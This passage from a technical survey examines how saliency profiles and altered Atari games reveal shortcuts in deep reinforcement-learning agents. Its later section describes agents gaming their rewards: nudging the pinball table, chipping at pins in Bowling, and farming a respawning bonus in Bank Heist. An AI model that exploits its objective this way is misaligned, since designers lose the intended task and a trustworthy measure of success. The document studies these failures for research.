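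The test works only if units or directions specialise in particular objects. Hilton and colleagues found that this specialisation depended on variety in training. On average, two researchers rated 20% of features as interpretable in agents trained on 100 levels and 84% in agents trained on 100,000. Hilton and colleagues treat these ratings as illustrative, because the judgements were subjective and not fully blind. Atari games have much less variety than CoinRun, so the networks of agents trained on them may be harder to edit in this way.

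The study also exposed a problem with cues that occur together. Some buzzsaws received both positive and negative contributions in neighbouring places, and Hilton and colleagues suspect that correlations in the game were responsible. In their example, a critic should raise its estimate by 2 percentage points when the end of a level appears, where there are both a coin and a long wall. The network could add 1 point for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both solutions would give the same output in every normal level but quite different saliency.

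### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In Pong, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle are even more closely linked. Delfosse and colleagues recorded both every ten frames over 100,000 frames of random play and found a correlation of 99.6%. Because the ball flickers on screen, they suggest the paddle may be the more reliable cue.

The PPO agents averaged 16.4 points in the normal game, compared with −20.7 for random play and 14.6 for a human player, but their performance collapsed when the opponent was not visible. Their saliency maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, so anyone filling in the standard form would probably have written that the agent had learned where the ball was going and would therefore return it. The collapse contradicts that claim. DQN agents with similar maps also failed.

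The maps may still have been accurate. Suppose the ball is at height 60 and three hypothetical agents each use a different rule to position their paddle. If the opponent is invisible, its height counts as 0.

| Rule | Normal play | Opponent invisible | Opponent stuck at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the ball's height | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Go to the opponent's height | 60 | 0 | 100 |
| Go to the average of the two | 60 | 30 | 80 |

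All three agents play identically in the normal game. The third does use the ball, and a profile with equal shares for the ball and the opponent would describe it correctly, but the agent would still miss the ball as soon as the opponent disappeared.

An object-level profile alone cannot reveal the shortcut, even with a perfect saliency method, partly because each entry combines all of an object's properties. An agent could use the ball's horizontal position to decide when to move and the opponent's height to decide where. The ball would then have a large share of the profile even though the agent ignored its height. A pixel-based profile cannot have separate entries for horizontal and vertical position, because the same pixels carry both.

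Another reason is that a good player might watch the opponent's paddle to place a shot out of the opponent's reach. An entry of 25% could reflect that skill or the shortcut, and no threshold separates the two. Any attention to the hint pixels, by contrast, was suspicious.

Delfosse and colleagues first saw the shortcut in an interpretable agent, whose decision tree explicitly used the relation between the two paddles. They needed the altered game to show that ordinary deep agents had the same weakness.

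The agents had never trained on a screen with one paddle, so making the opponent invisible is not an ideal test. A second version, LazyEnemy, avoids this problem by keeping both paddles and the ball on the screen. Blüml and colleagues explain that it reads the ball's horizontal speed from the console's memory. Whenever the ball is moving towards the agent, it holds the opponent's paddle still by overwriting the paddle's height with its previous value, so the height no longer indicates where the ball is. The agents did worse in this version too.

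The LazyEnemy game also allows a prediction about where the agent moves, which is more specific than predicting a lower score. An agent that copies the opponent should move towards the opponent's frozen paddle, and one that averages the positions of the paddle and the ball should stop between them. Recording the position of the agent's paddle would distinguish these rules from a general breakdown in play.

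Avoiding the shortcut did not lower the score. In the normal game, readable agents without information about the opponent averaged 17.5 points, compared with 17.2 for those with the full set of inputs. Delfosse and colleagues also trained agents with a small extra reward for keeping the paddle close to the ball, and these agents did not rely on the opponent.

### How far newer tests answer the objections

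Beylier and colleagues accept that a profile alone cannot show that an agent uses the features it attends to. In their framework, quantification makes the first part of a claim much less subjective, and the behavioural tests address the third part, which concerns what the agent does.

In Breakout, recolouring the bricks hurt the performance of the agents that attended to them most, but changing a similar number of pixels elsewhere did not. In custom Pong, agents that had to choose between two balls mostly played the one they attended to more. Both results link the profile to behaviour, a link missing from 43 of the 46 claims in the earlier survey.

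The second part of a claim, what the agent has learned about the object, remains mostly untested. An agent that fails with recoloured bricks may use the bricks to find gaps or to judge how far the game has progressed. Or it may not use them, and fail because a large area with a new brightness disturbs the filters that detect the ball. An agent whose network responds strongly to bricks would be more vulnerable to this disturbance. Moving the bricks while keeping their colour, as Atrey and colleagues did, would help distinguish these explanations if the researcher also recorded the agent's shots.

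A third test does separate two redundant cues, the sight of the buttons and their remembered positions. Beylier and colleagues moved the buttons around while training agents on a task for the simulated arm, so the agents could not rely on memory. These agents paid more attention to the buttons than agents trained with fixed ones. This shows that attention adapts to the task, but it compares agents with different training. Moving the buttons for an agent trained with fixed ones would test more directly whether that agent relies on seeing them.

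None of these tests checks for the Pong shortcut, which may affect the custom Pong results. The opponent in custom Pong also follows the ball, so the agents' early attention to its paddle could mean that they use the paddle as a substitute for the ball. Testing the agents at a series of checkpoints with the opponent frozen, as in LazyEnemy, would show whether they become dependent on the opponent when their attention to it rises.

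Some altered games are no easier than the original. Human players tested by Blüml and colleagues scored lower in Ms. Pac-Man after the maze changed, so an agent's failure on the altered maze is weaker evidence of a shortcut.

### A checklist for published claims

- Does the claim name the objects, what the agent has learned about them, and a behaviour that would prove it wrong?
- Did the researchers form the claim on one set of agents or episodes and test it on another?
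- Did they measure what the agent did after the change? New saliency maps alone cannot confirm an explanation of behaviour.
- Did the change affect only the cue in question, and did a change of similar size elsewhere serve as a control?
- Does another cue usually move or appear together with this one? If so, the test has to separate them.
- Could the agent have failed because the screen was unfamiliar or the game had become harder? Results from human players help with the second possibility.
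- Does the agent make the specific mistake that the claim predicts, or does its score merely fall?
- How many separately trained agents show the effect, and does it appear with more than one saliency method?

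## Comparing algorithms that earn similar scores

The recoloured-brick test in Breakout was part of a larger comparison of learning algorithms, with ten agents per algorithm in each of the four Atari games. Beylier and colleagues wanted to know whether algorithms that reach similar scores also come to rely on the same parts of the screen.

### The brick wall in Breakout

The profiles changed in similar ways early in training, then diverged. The table gives approximate values for trained agents. The last two columns show how the score changed when the researchers recoloured part of the screen, with −1 for a complete loss and 0 for no change.

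| Algorithm | Score | Attention to bricks | Bricks recoloured | Score display and wall recoloured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 400 | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| PPO | 400 | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| QR-DQN | 400 | 60% | near −1 | 0 |
| DQN | 200 | 60% | near −1 | 0 |

DQN's different attention profile might be associated with its weaker play, so QR-DQN is the fair comparison. QR-DQN matched A2C and PPO on score but paid three times as much attention to the bricks, and it failed when the bricks changed colour, a weakness that the reward curves did not show.

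The measure of robustness is

Δr = (r_perturbed − r_unaltered) / r_unaltered

where r is the average reward over ten episodes. An agent that falls from 400 points to 20 has a Δr of −0.95. Beylier and colleagues repeated the test on all ten agents per algorithm after every million training steps. As a control, they recoloured the score display and the wall above the bricks, which together cover about as many pixels as the bricks.

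The control shows that a large colour change alone does not disrupt these agents' play. The control is imperfect because the ball spends much more time near the bricks than near the score display, and new brick colours could make the ball harder to detect. However, A2C and PPO agents also have to detect the ball against the recoloured bricks, and they played about as well as before.

### What the replay buffer explains

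Beylier and colleagues suspected that DQN and QR-DQN agents attend to the bricks because the replay buffer lets rare but informative events, such as particular brick patterns, influence training many times. They trained DQN and QR-DQN agents with buffers of 100, 1,000, 100,000 (the size used in the main study) and 1,000,000 steps of experience, with three agents per size.

Attention to the bricks reached about 60% with the two larger buffers but fell to as little as 25% with smaller ones, close to the level of A2C and PPO. DQN agents with small buffers also coped better with recoloured bricks than those with large buffers, although their scores in the normal game were similar. The effect was weaker in QR-DQN, so something else must contribute to its sensitivity.

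The size of the replay buffer determines how long each experience stays in use, not how often the agent reuses it. DQN draws 32 samples after every four steps of play, or eight per new step, so it uses each experience about eight times on average regardless of buffer size. A buffer of 100 steps holds about seven seconds of Breakout, during which the wall hardly changes. A buffer of a million steps contains screens with full, half-cleared and nearly empty walls, so the state of the wall can help the network predict how many points are still to come.

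This variety cannot be the whole explanation either. A2C and PPO played 100 games in parallel, which also mixes walls at different stages, yet their agents gave the bricks only about 20% of their attention. Old experience may also matter because it comes from earlier, weaker versions of the agent, so the network has to predict values for situations that its current play no longer produces.

For DQN, the experiment is good evidence that buffer size affects attention, because nothing else differed between the groups. It is weaker evidence that attention to the bricks causes the failures, since a large buffer could cause both separately. The evidence for a causal link would be stronger if, among QR-DQN agents with the same buffer size, those with the most attention on the bricks also lost the most points.

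### Algorithm or settings?

Buffer size is only one of the settings that differed:

| Setting | A2C | PPO | DQN | QR-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.0007 | 0.00025 | 0.0001 | 0.00005 |
| Discount factor | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Replay buffer | None | None | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Samples drawn per update | – | – | 32 | 64 |
| Steps between target updates | – | – | 1,000 | 10,000 |

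The last row refers to a delayed copy of the network that DQN and QR-DQN use to calculate their training targets. Beylier and colleagues define an algorithm as the learning rule together with its settings, as most benchmarks do. Comparing algorithms defined this way suits someone choosing between ready-made packages, which come with their settings, but it doesn't support the claim that learning action values in itself leads to a focus on bricks.

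Of these differences, the discount factor can be ruled out as the main cause, because it is the same for A2C and DQN, which differ greatly in their attention to bricks. The type of output is a more plausible cause. DQN and QR-DQN have to predict future points, which the remaining bricks help predict, whereas the policy output of A2C and PPO only selects a move. However, DQN agents with small buffers also predict future points, and they gave the bricks much less attention. The learning rate has not been ruled out, since A2C's was 14 times QR-DQN's and no experiment has varied it alone.

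### A rank test for all four games

To test whether profiles differ by algorithm in all four games, Beylier and colleagues used ANOSIM (analysis of similarities). The method checks whether agents trained with the same algorithm have more similar profiles than agents trained with different ones. It measures the distance between every pair of profiles, ranks the distances from smallest to largest, and compares the average ranks:

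R = (average rank between groups − average rank within groups) / (n(n − 1)/4)

Here n is the number of agents. R is 1 if every distance within a group is smaller than every distance between groups. It is around 0 if the distances don't depend on how the agents are grouped.

Suppose two DQN agents give the bricks 62% and 40% of their attention, two PPO agents give them 25% and 20%, and the rest goes to the ball. With only two objects, the difference in brick share puts the pairs in the right order:

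| Pair | Difference | Rank | Same algorithm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO 25%, PPO 20% | 5 | 1 | Yes |
| DQN 40%, PPO 25% | 15 | 2 | No |
| DQN 40%, PPO 20% | 20 | 3 | No |
| DQN 62%, DQN 40% | 22 | 4 | Yes |
| DQN 62%, PPO 25% | 37 | 5 | No |
| DQN 62%, PPO 20% | 42 | 6 | No |

The average rank is 2.5 within the groups and 4 between them, and n(n − 1)/4 is 3, so R = 1.5/3 = 0.5. If the second DQN agent gave the bricks 52% instead of 40%, R would be 1. It would also be 1 if the DQN agents gave them 32% and 31% and the PPO agents 28% and 27%. R therefore measures how cleanly the groups separate, not how far apart they are.

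To get a p-value, the test shuffles the algorithm labels at random and recalculates R. The p-value is the share of all results, including the real one, that are at least as high as the real R. With four agents there are only three ways to form two pairs, so even a perfect separation would give p = 1/3. With 40 agents there are vastly more, and Beylier and colleagues sampled 99 of them for each game:

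| Game | R | p |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| Space Invaders | 0.88 | 0.01 |
| Breakout | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.93 | 0.01 |

With 99 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 0.01, which means that no shuffled grouping separated the profiles as well as the real one. The evidence may therefore have been stronger in some games than in others, even though the p-values are identical. Using 9,999 shuffles could have given values as low as 0.0001.

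A high R also doesn't show that all four algorithms differ from one another. In every game, though, DQN must differ from QR-DQN, or A2C from PPO, or both. If the algorithms within each of these two families shared a profile, a third of the comparisons between algorithms would be between agents with no real difference. R would then be only about 0.67 even if the families were perfectly separated, and all four values are higher than that.

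In Breakout, part of the separation comes from the weaker DQN agents. An ANOSIM on only A2C, PPO and QR-DQN would better test whether equally good players have different profiles.

Beylier and colleagues also found clearly different profiles with each of the other three saliency methods, for which they trained five agents per algorithm on Breakout and Space Invaders. The size of the differences varied with the method, so the factor of three for the bricks in Breakout applies only to layer-wise relevance propagation.

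### Testing trained agents on changed games

In the HackAtari study, Blüml and colleagues approached the same problem by measuring scores on altered games, without looking inside the networks. They took most of their agents from public collections and did not train them on the altered versions. The number of alterations is given as 30 in the running text, but the full list has 32.

Each agent played 30 episodes per version. The researchers summarised the scores with the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters and averages the rest. Their measure of performance change also takes account of random play:

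PC = [(M_mod − R_mod) − (M_orig − R_orig)] / |M_orig − R_orig|

M is the agent's score and R is the score of an agent that moves at random, in the modified and original games. Correcting for random play matters in games with negative scores. In Pong, where random play scores about −21, a DQN agent's score fell from 19 to −15. Its PC is −0.86, so it lost 86% of its advantage over random play. The simpler Δr would be −1.8, which is hard to interpret.

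The correction can also produce odd results. In Bowling, PPO's score rose from 67 to 80 after the change, but the score for random play rose from 63 to 90, so the formula gives a large loss.

The table shows five of the changes. Like A2C, IMPALA trains an actor and a critic, but has a more complex network and spreads data collection over many machines.

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
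|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Pong, opponent freezes | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Kangaroo, no dangers | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Frostbite, ice floes still | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved 3 pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |

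Judging by the published scores, DQN lost more than half its performance on 14 of the 15 game modifications that people also played. PPO lost that much on 13, IMPALA on 10, and two refinements of DQN, i-DQN and M-DQN, on 13 and 12 respectively. A loss doesn't always suggest that the agent relied on a shortcut. In Kangaroo, for example, the modification removed the monkeys, which players can punch for points.

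The human results come from 128 of the 160 people who completed the study, with eight or nine people per game. Some gains are clear, as in Freeway, where the 95% confidence interval was 12 to 22 before the change and 32 to 39 after it. Others are uncertain. In Breakout, the score rose from 8 to 10 points, but the intervals of 3 to 14 and 4 to 19 largely overlap.

People also had two advantages over the agents. They always played the changed version last, after at least 25 minutes of practice on the original, and the information page for Freeway told them that the cars would be stopped. The size of the human gains is therefore unreliable. But the agents' scores fell so far that the contrast would remain even if people had scored the same on both versions.

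### Do the two kinds of evidence agree?

Two of the HackAtari changes recolour parts of Breakout, which allows a rough check on the finding about bricks. C51 is another refinement of DQN.

| Algorithm | Normal | All bricks red | Ball and paddle red |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 123 | 144 | 4 |
| C51 | 41 | 23 | 2 |
| i-DQN | 259 | 103 | 8 |
| M-DQN | 284 | 261 | 15 |
| PPO | 391 | 413 | 4 |
| IMPALA | 303 | 247 | 76 |

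The first four algorithms all learn from a replay buffer, so the earlier result suggests that red bricks should lower their scores sharply. But only i-DQN lost more than half its score, and DQN lost nothing. One possible reason is that the networks receive greyscale images, in which red may be closer in brightness to the original bricks than the colour Beylier and colleagues used. The agents also came from different software and trained for 200 million frames.

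Nobody has computed attention profiles for the HackAtari agents. If that DQN gave the bricks 60% of its attention, a high share would be a poor predictor of failure, whereas a share of 20% would support the link between the two. Many of these agents are public, so computing their profiles would take little work.

The last column shows that PPO's robustness was specific to the bricks, since its agents lost almost all of their score when the ball and paddle changed colour. If Beylier and colleagues had recoloured only the ball and paddle, PPO might have looked as fragile as QR-DQN. To rank algorithms fairly by robustness, researchers need to change the objects that each algorithm relies on, and attention profiles can help identify those objects.

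In Space Invaders, moving the shields by three pixels reduced performance by 70% to 91% for DQN, i-DQN and M-DQN, but by only 19% for PPO and 29% for IMPALA. The game's object list includes the shields as "hiding spots". If the explanation for Breakout also applies here, agents trained with a replay buffer should give the shields a larger share of attention than PPO agents do.

The two methods therefore need different things and fail in different places:

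| | Attention profile | Score on a changed game |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Share of saliency on each object | Gain or loss of points |
| Requirements | The network's weights and labelled images | A game that researchers can edit |
| Cost per agent | Saliency maps for about 50 images | About 30 episodes per change |
| Main gaps | How the agent uses an object, and anything missing from the list | Which cue caused a loss, and any cue that nobody changed |

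Testing agents on changed games takes more episodes with each added agent or version. Blüml and colleagues needed about 18,000 episodes to test 12 types of agent on about 50 versions, including the originals. Profiles require fewer runs of the network, but someone has to label the objects in each game.

### Removing the background

Another response to shortcuts is to limit what the agent can see. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, proposed a method called OCCAM, which blacks out everything outside the boxes around detected objects. "Attention" in the title means this filter, which the designer applies before the network receives the image. They trained PPO agents with four versions:

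- Object masks keep each object's original appearance.
- Binary masks replace each object with a plain white box.
- Class masks give all objects of one type the same shade.
- Planes put each type of object in a separate image.

The masked agents matched or outperformed ordinary ones in the normal games overall. Their results on changed games were mixed:

| Game | Ordinary screen | Object masks | Binary masks |
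|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Pong, opponent freezes | −4 | 20 | 11 |
| River Raid | 7,849 | 7,939 | 8,077 |
| River Raid, different river | 6,689 | 2,904 | 2,705 |

In Pong, masking greatly reduced dependence on the opponent's paddle, even though the paddle was still visible. Blüml and colleagues suggest that a convolutional network can more easily use the ball, which is next to the paddle at contact, when the image is uncluttered. The score of an agent that received the same objects as a list of coordinates fell to −21, so information about objects alone is not enough.

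In River Raid, the masks removed one source of shortcuts but encouraged another. The player flies a jet along a river and must avoid the banks, which the masks remove. The masked agents still learned to play well, apparently by learning the river's course. When the course changed, they lost almost two thirds of their score, while ordinary agents lost 15%. A profile over the visible objects would not have revealed the new shortcut, because it relied on something that was no longer on the screen.

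Resistance to colour changes also comes partly from the input format. A binary mask contains no colour, so repainting an object cannot affect the agent as long as the detector still finds it. In the HackAtari tests, a binary-mask agent scored 259 in normal Breakout and 256 with a red ball and paddle. An agent using object masks, which keep the colours, fell from 216 to 99. Stopping the cars in Freeway reduced both agents' scores to zero.

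### What a benchmark report could contain

The most recent proposal is to make tests on changed games a standard part of evaluation. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote more than 45 Atari games to run on graphics processors and to let researchers edit the rules directly. For each game and change, they ask for the score in the normal game, the score in the changed game, and the performance change. They also plot the absolute performance change, since a gain of 80% and a loss of 80% would otherwise average to zero.

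PPO agents trained on 15 of the rewritten games performed worse under most of the changes, including some that made the game easier. Training for 100 million steps from pixels takes less than an hour on a single A100 GPU, so repeating such tests with many agents is practical. The games closely imitate the originals but are not exact copies, and Delfosse and colleagues do not expect agents to transfer directly between the two.

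None of the three numbers shows which part of the screen an agent relies on. Beylier and colleagues propose also comparing algorithms by the diversity of attention patterns. JAXtari would make this easier because its games supply object positions along with the image, which removes much of the labelling work.

In a benchmark report, attention profiles would mainly help researchers choose which tests to run. They cannot rank algorithms as scores do, because giving the bricks 20% of the attention is not better than giving them 60% unless the difference has consequences. For each game, researchers would publish each algorithm's score and profile, including the share of attention on the background. They would then change the object with the highest share for each algorithm, test every algorithm on every change, and add a control change of similar size. In Breakout, this would mean testing every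 algorithm with recoloured bricks and with a recoloured ball.

The report should give results for each agent, because an average can hide that three agents out of ten collapsed. It should also list each algorithm's settings, especially the replay buffer size, and repeat the profiles with a second saliency method. Delfosse and colleagues recommend separating changes to appearance, movement, reward and difficulty, because some of these changes alter the best strategy and so do not test whether the agent learned the original task properly.

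Blüml and colleagues warn that developers may start to fit their agents to a fixed, published set of changes. Good results would then be weak evidence about other shortcuts. Profiles carry a similar risk if developers train for a particular pattern of saliency. Benchmark organisers could keep some changes secret and replace them regularly, which is easier when a new change takes a few lines of code.

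## Finding strategies the designer did not intend

A reward function defines success but not how to achieve it. An agent can reach a high score by a method the designer never considered, and its reward curve will look as good as if it had played the intended way.

### Pinball without flippers

In the Atari game Video Pinball, the player keeps a ball in play with flippers near the bottom of the table. The player can also nudge the table to steer the ball, but too much nudging causes a tilt, which the game penalises. Lapuschkin and colleagues trained a DQN agent that steered the ball by nudging the table, without using the flippers or causing a tilt.

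Their LRP heatmaps changed as the agent carried out its strategy:

- At first, relevance was on the ball and on a pipe at the top right. The agent nudged the ball through this pipe four times. Each pass scored points, and the fourth earned an extra ball.
- During these passes, relevance also fell on a row of icons at the bottom of the screen, which change each time the ball goes through.
- After the fourth pass, the screen flashed white. Relevance left the icons and moved to a pipe at the top left. The agent then sent the ball through that pipe over and over, which earned more points and increased a bonus that the game pays when the player loses the ball.

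The heatmaps ignored the flippers throughout the game.

DQN agents score far above the human reference in Video Pinball, but the reference is weak. The first row of this table comes from *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) and the second from *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015):

| Start of each game | Random play | Human tester | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
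| Usual start | 16,257 | 17,298 | 42,684 |
| Position taken from human play | 20,452 | 15,641 | 20,228 |

The usual scale sets random play at 0% and the human tester at 100%. DQN reaches about 2,500% in the first row, largely because the tester barely beat random play. In the second row, DQN does no better than random play. Lapuschkin and colleagues trained their own agent, so these figures don't measure how well nudging would work from unfamiliar positions.

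### What watching the game would have shown

Lapuschkin and colleagues noticed in the heatmaps that relevance had moved away from the flippers, then looked at the corresponding games and found the nudging. Anyone watching a few games could also have noticed that the flippers never moved and that the ball kept going through the same pipes. A count of the agent's actions would have revealed the unused flippers even faster.

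Low relevance on the flippers was a useful warning, but it could not prove that the agent didn't use them, because saliency measures which inputs affect the network, not which controls the agent operates. The flippers stay in the same place on the table, so a good player could time each press from the position of the ball alone.

The heatmaps suggest that the agent used the icons to keep count and time its change of pipes, which would not have been apparent from watching it play. The white flash could also have been the signal. To test this, a researcher could freeze the icons after the second pass and leave the flash in place. The agent should then stay at the right-hand pipe after the fourth pass if it relies on the icons, but move on if it reacts to the flash.

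Neither kind of evidence shows whether the strategy is acceptable. Lapuschkin and colleagues point out that the agent maximised its reward within the rules of the game, as it was trained to do. But a real pinball machine tilts after a few strong nudges, and an update to the game could make the strategy useless. The strategy is therefore a problem if the goal is an agent that can play pinball, rather than just a high score.

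Other unintended strategies are easier to find by watching the agent play. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) describes agents that avoided strikes and spares in Bowling. Standard training limits every reward to between −1 and 1, which makes many small rewards worth more than a single large one, and the agents learned to knock the pins down bit by bit. In Bank Heist, an agent discovered that bonuses reappear when the level changes and collected the same one until time ran out. An attention profile might not reveal the Bowling strategy, because a good bowler would also attend to the ball and the pins.

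### Three sets of rules in custom Pong

The pinball study describes a strategy after the fact. To test whether profiles reflect what a reward teaches, Beylier and colleagues built three versions of Pong with almost the same images but different rules:

| | One ball | Distractor | Two rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main ball | +1 if it passes the opponent, −1 if it passes the agent | Same | Same |
| Second ball | None | No reward | +1 for each return, −1 for each miss |
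| Second ball at the opponent's paddle | – | Bounces off | Passes through |
| Points the agent needs to win | 21 | 21 | 41 |

In every version, the opponent's paddle follows the height of the main ball, and the opponent wins at 21 points.

When both balls arrive together and the agent can reach only one, the rewards favour different choices in the two games. In the distractor game, returning the main ball avoids losing 1 point, and returning the second ball gains nothing. In the two-reward game, returning the second ball and missing the main one gives +1 − 1 = 0. Returning the main ball and missing the second gives −1 immediately and at best +1 later, if the opponent misses. On these rewards alone, returning the second ball is at least as good.

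The final profiles of 50 A2C agents per version fit this calculation. Agents from the one-ball and distractor games attended more to the main ball, and agents from the two-reward game attended more to the second. The other three saliency methods showed the same preferences, although less distinctly than LRP.

Beylier and colleagues compared the distractor and two-reward groups with ANOSIM, the rank test they also used to compare algorithms. They left out the one-ball game because it has no second ball. Profiles from the same game were almost always more alike than profiles from different games (R = 0.97, p = 0.01).

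They attribute the difference to the rewards, but the two games also have different winning scores, and the second ball passes through the opponent's paddle in only one of them. This changes the ball's path and may change how useful it is to follow. A cleaner comparison would keep the second ball's movement and the winning score the same in both games and change only the reward.

### Choosing between two balls

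Beylier and colleagues then checked whether the agents' choices matched their profiles. They prepared 100 situations in which both balls reach the agent's side at the same moment, further apart than the length of the paddle, so the agent can hit only one. The later study ran this test on 20 trained agents per version.

Agents mostly hit the ball that had received more attention. Distractor-trained agents preferred the main ball but still hit the second one in some trials, even though it had never earned them a point. The profiles had suggested this, because these agents still gave the second ball some attention.

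This is good evidence that the profile and the behaviour change together when the game changes, but weaker evidence that attention to a ball makes an agent play it. In the 2024 study, Beylier and colleagues plotted each agent's relative attention to the balls against its relative number of hits, and the agents formed two clusters, one for each game. The same clusters would appear if the game's rules affected attention and behaviour separately. If the two were more closely linked, they should also vary together within a single game, so the distractor-trained agents that attend most to the second ball should hit it most often.

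Some hits may also be accidents. An agent moving to hit the main ball could miss badly and end up in the path of the second. The agents from the one-ball game, included for reference, never trained with a second ball. If they hit it as often as distractor-trained agents do, the behavior need not come from training with a distractor.

### Why swapping the colours is a weak control

The agents might have preferred a ball for its colour rather than its role. To check this, Beylier and colleagues trained 20 new agents per version with the colours of the two balls swapped. The pattern of attention stayed the same. The main text of the later study says the agents' choices also stayed the same, but the appendix cited for this claim reports only attention profiles.

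The swap also barely changed the network's input. One ball is off-white, with red, green and blue values of 236 each, and the other is yellow, with values of 255, 255 and 0. After the standard conversion to grey, the off-white ball has a brightness of 236 and the yellow ball about 226, on a scale from 0 to 255, so swapping the colours changes each ball's brightness by about 4% of the scale.

The two balls look similar and bounce by the same rules, so it is unclear how distractor-trained agents tell them apart. The agents may rely on the small difference in brightness, or on the opponent's paddle, which is always close to the height of the main ball. A researcher could repeat the choice test with the opponent following the second ball. If the agents switched to that ball, they would be using the opponent to identify which ball counts.

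### When the displayed score changes the choice

In the 2024 study, agents from the two-reward game paid more attention to the displayed scores than agents from the other games. To check whether this was an error in the saliency maps, Beylier and colleagues changed the numbers on the screen and repeated the choice test. The later study does not include this check.

The trials covered all 861 combinations of 0 to 40 points for the agent and 0 to 20 for the opponent. Each of the 50 agents faced the same 100 situations with every combination, a total of 86,100 trials per agent.

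The displayed scores affected which ball the agents hit, but not in the same way for every agent. Some preferred the main ball until their own displayed score approached 40, then tended to choose the second ball. Others changed their preference when the opponent's displayed score passed 10. Choosing the second ball may be sensible for an agent close to 41 points, because returning it scores immediately, while the main ball still has to get past the opponent.

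Here a profile led the researchers to a discovery that they could not have made from the reward curve and that an observer would probably have missed. The test is also stronger than the colour swap because it changed only the suspected cue and measured behaviour. Its main weakness is that the researchers standardised each agent's results before grouping the agents, so the resulting patterns show when an agent's preference shifted but not by how much.

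In the later study, methods other than LRP highlighted the agent's displayed score, and Beylier and colleagues suspected that this saliency had spilled over from the paddle. Spillover may well explain part of it, but in the two-reward game at least some of the attention to the score display reflects a real influence on play.

### Why the worthless ball keeps some attention

In 2024, Beylier and colleagues noted that agents trained with a distracting second ball had not learned to ignore it "despite achieving an optimal performance score". They suggested that such a finding could lead designers to change the environment or the reward. Whether a change is needed depends on why the agents still attend to the second ball.

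It could be a flaw that loses points. In the choice test, every hit on the second ball meant missing the main one, which would lose a point in the real game. An optimal score suggests that this rarely matters in normal play, but a maximum score can hide small losses. The time an agent takes to reach 21 points would be a more sensitive measure.

The attention could instead be a harmless leftover habit. If the agent follows the second ball only while the main one is far away, the habit doesn't lower its reward, so training would not push the agent to drop it. A third possibility is that the balls look so similar that filters that detect one also respond to the other.

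An agent may even be able to use the second ball to work out where the main ball is. At the start of each rally, both balls leave the middle of the screen at the same speed, in the same horizontal direction and in opposite vertical directions. Until one of them reaches a paddle, the second ball's height roughly mirrors the main ball's.

Each explanation suggests a different experiment:

| Explanation | Change to the distractor game | Expected result |
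|---|---|---|
| Costly flaw | Remove the second ball after training | Agents win faster |
| Harmless leftover | Continue training with a small penalty for hitting the second ball | Hits and attention fall |
| Similar appearance | Train new agents with a much darker second ball | Hits and attention fall, with no change in reward |
| Useful cue | Train new agents with an independent starting direction for the second ball | Attention falls |

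More than one explanation may be right. The darker ball is the best place to start, because it is easy to make and corrects the main weakness of the colour swap.

### Timers and clouds in Sonic

Agents can also learn to rely on parts of the screen that have nothing to do with the task but change as the agent makes progress. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, call this observational overfitting. Their example is Sonic the Hedgehog, where the character runs through a scrolling landscape. The agents trained on 47 levels, with reward for moving forward, and then played 11 new ones.

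Saliency maps made with the blur method highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the top left corner, as well as clouds and textures in the background. None of these shows an obstacle or an enemy, but the timer advances as the level goes on and the background moves backwards as Sonic runs forwards, so both indicate how far the agent has got. Because the game is deterministic, like Amidar, an agent can time its moves by such a cue alone.

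Song and colleagues confirmed that the scoreboard was sufficient by training agents that received no other part of the screen. These agents still reached the target of 5,000 points on the training levels. The researchers also trained agents on the normal screen with a black rectangle over the scoreboard, and their average reward on the new levels rose:

| Network | Scoreboard visible | Scoreboard covered |
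|---|---|---|
| NatureCNN | 1,052 | 1,141 |
| IMPALA | 1,130 | 1,250 |

Covering the scoreboard raised scores by about 8% and 11%, or two to three times the standard deviation between runs, which was 40. The scoreboard therefore did some harm, but the agents still scored far below 5,000 points with it covered. These scores are not strictly comparable with the 5,000 figure because the test games began at various points in the levels, but the scoreboard probably accounts for only a small part of the agents' difficulty with new levels. The clouds, which this experiment left visible, may account for more.

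### Why training does not remove a useless cue

A simplified version of the mathematical argument by Song and colleagues shows how an agent can keep relying on a background that it doesn't need. Suppose the correct action is a number s, and the agent receives s twice, once from the game and once from a background that happens to match it. The agent's action is

a = w₁·s + w₂·s

where w₁ is the weight on the game and w₂ the weight on the background. Any two weights that add up to 1 give perfect results in training. If the weights start at 0.1 and 0.3, gradient descent raises both by the same amount, because the two inputs are identical, and stops at 0.4 and 0.6.

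In a new level, the background shows −s instead, so the action becomes 0.4s − 0.6s = −0.2s, which has the wrong sign. The perfect training reward did not reveal this problem, but a gradient map would have put 60% of the saliency on the background.

Song and colleagues proved the corresponding result for a linear agent with many inputs. With a single training level, gradient descent cannot remove the part of the initial weights that has no effect on the training reward. Adding levels with different backgrounds helps because the background no longer predicts the correct action, so training reduces its weight.

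This result makes it more plausible that the agent's attention to the second ball in Pong is a harmless leftover, since training removes a habit only if the habit affects the reward. But the proof does not apply directly, because deep networks are not linear and the second ball moves differently from one rally to the next.

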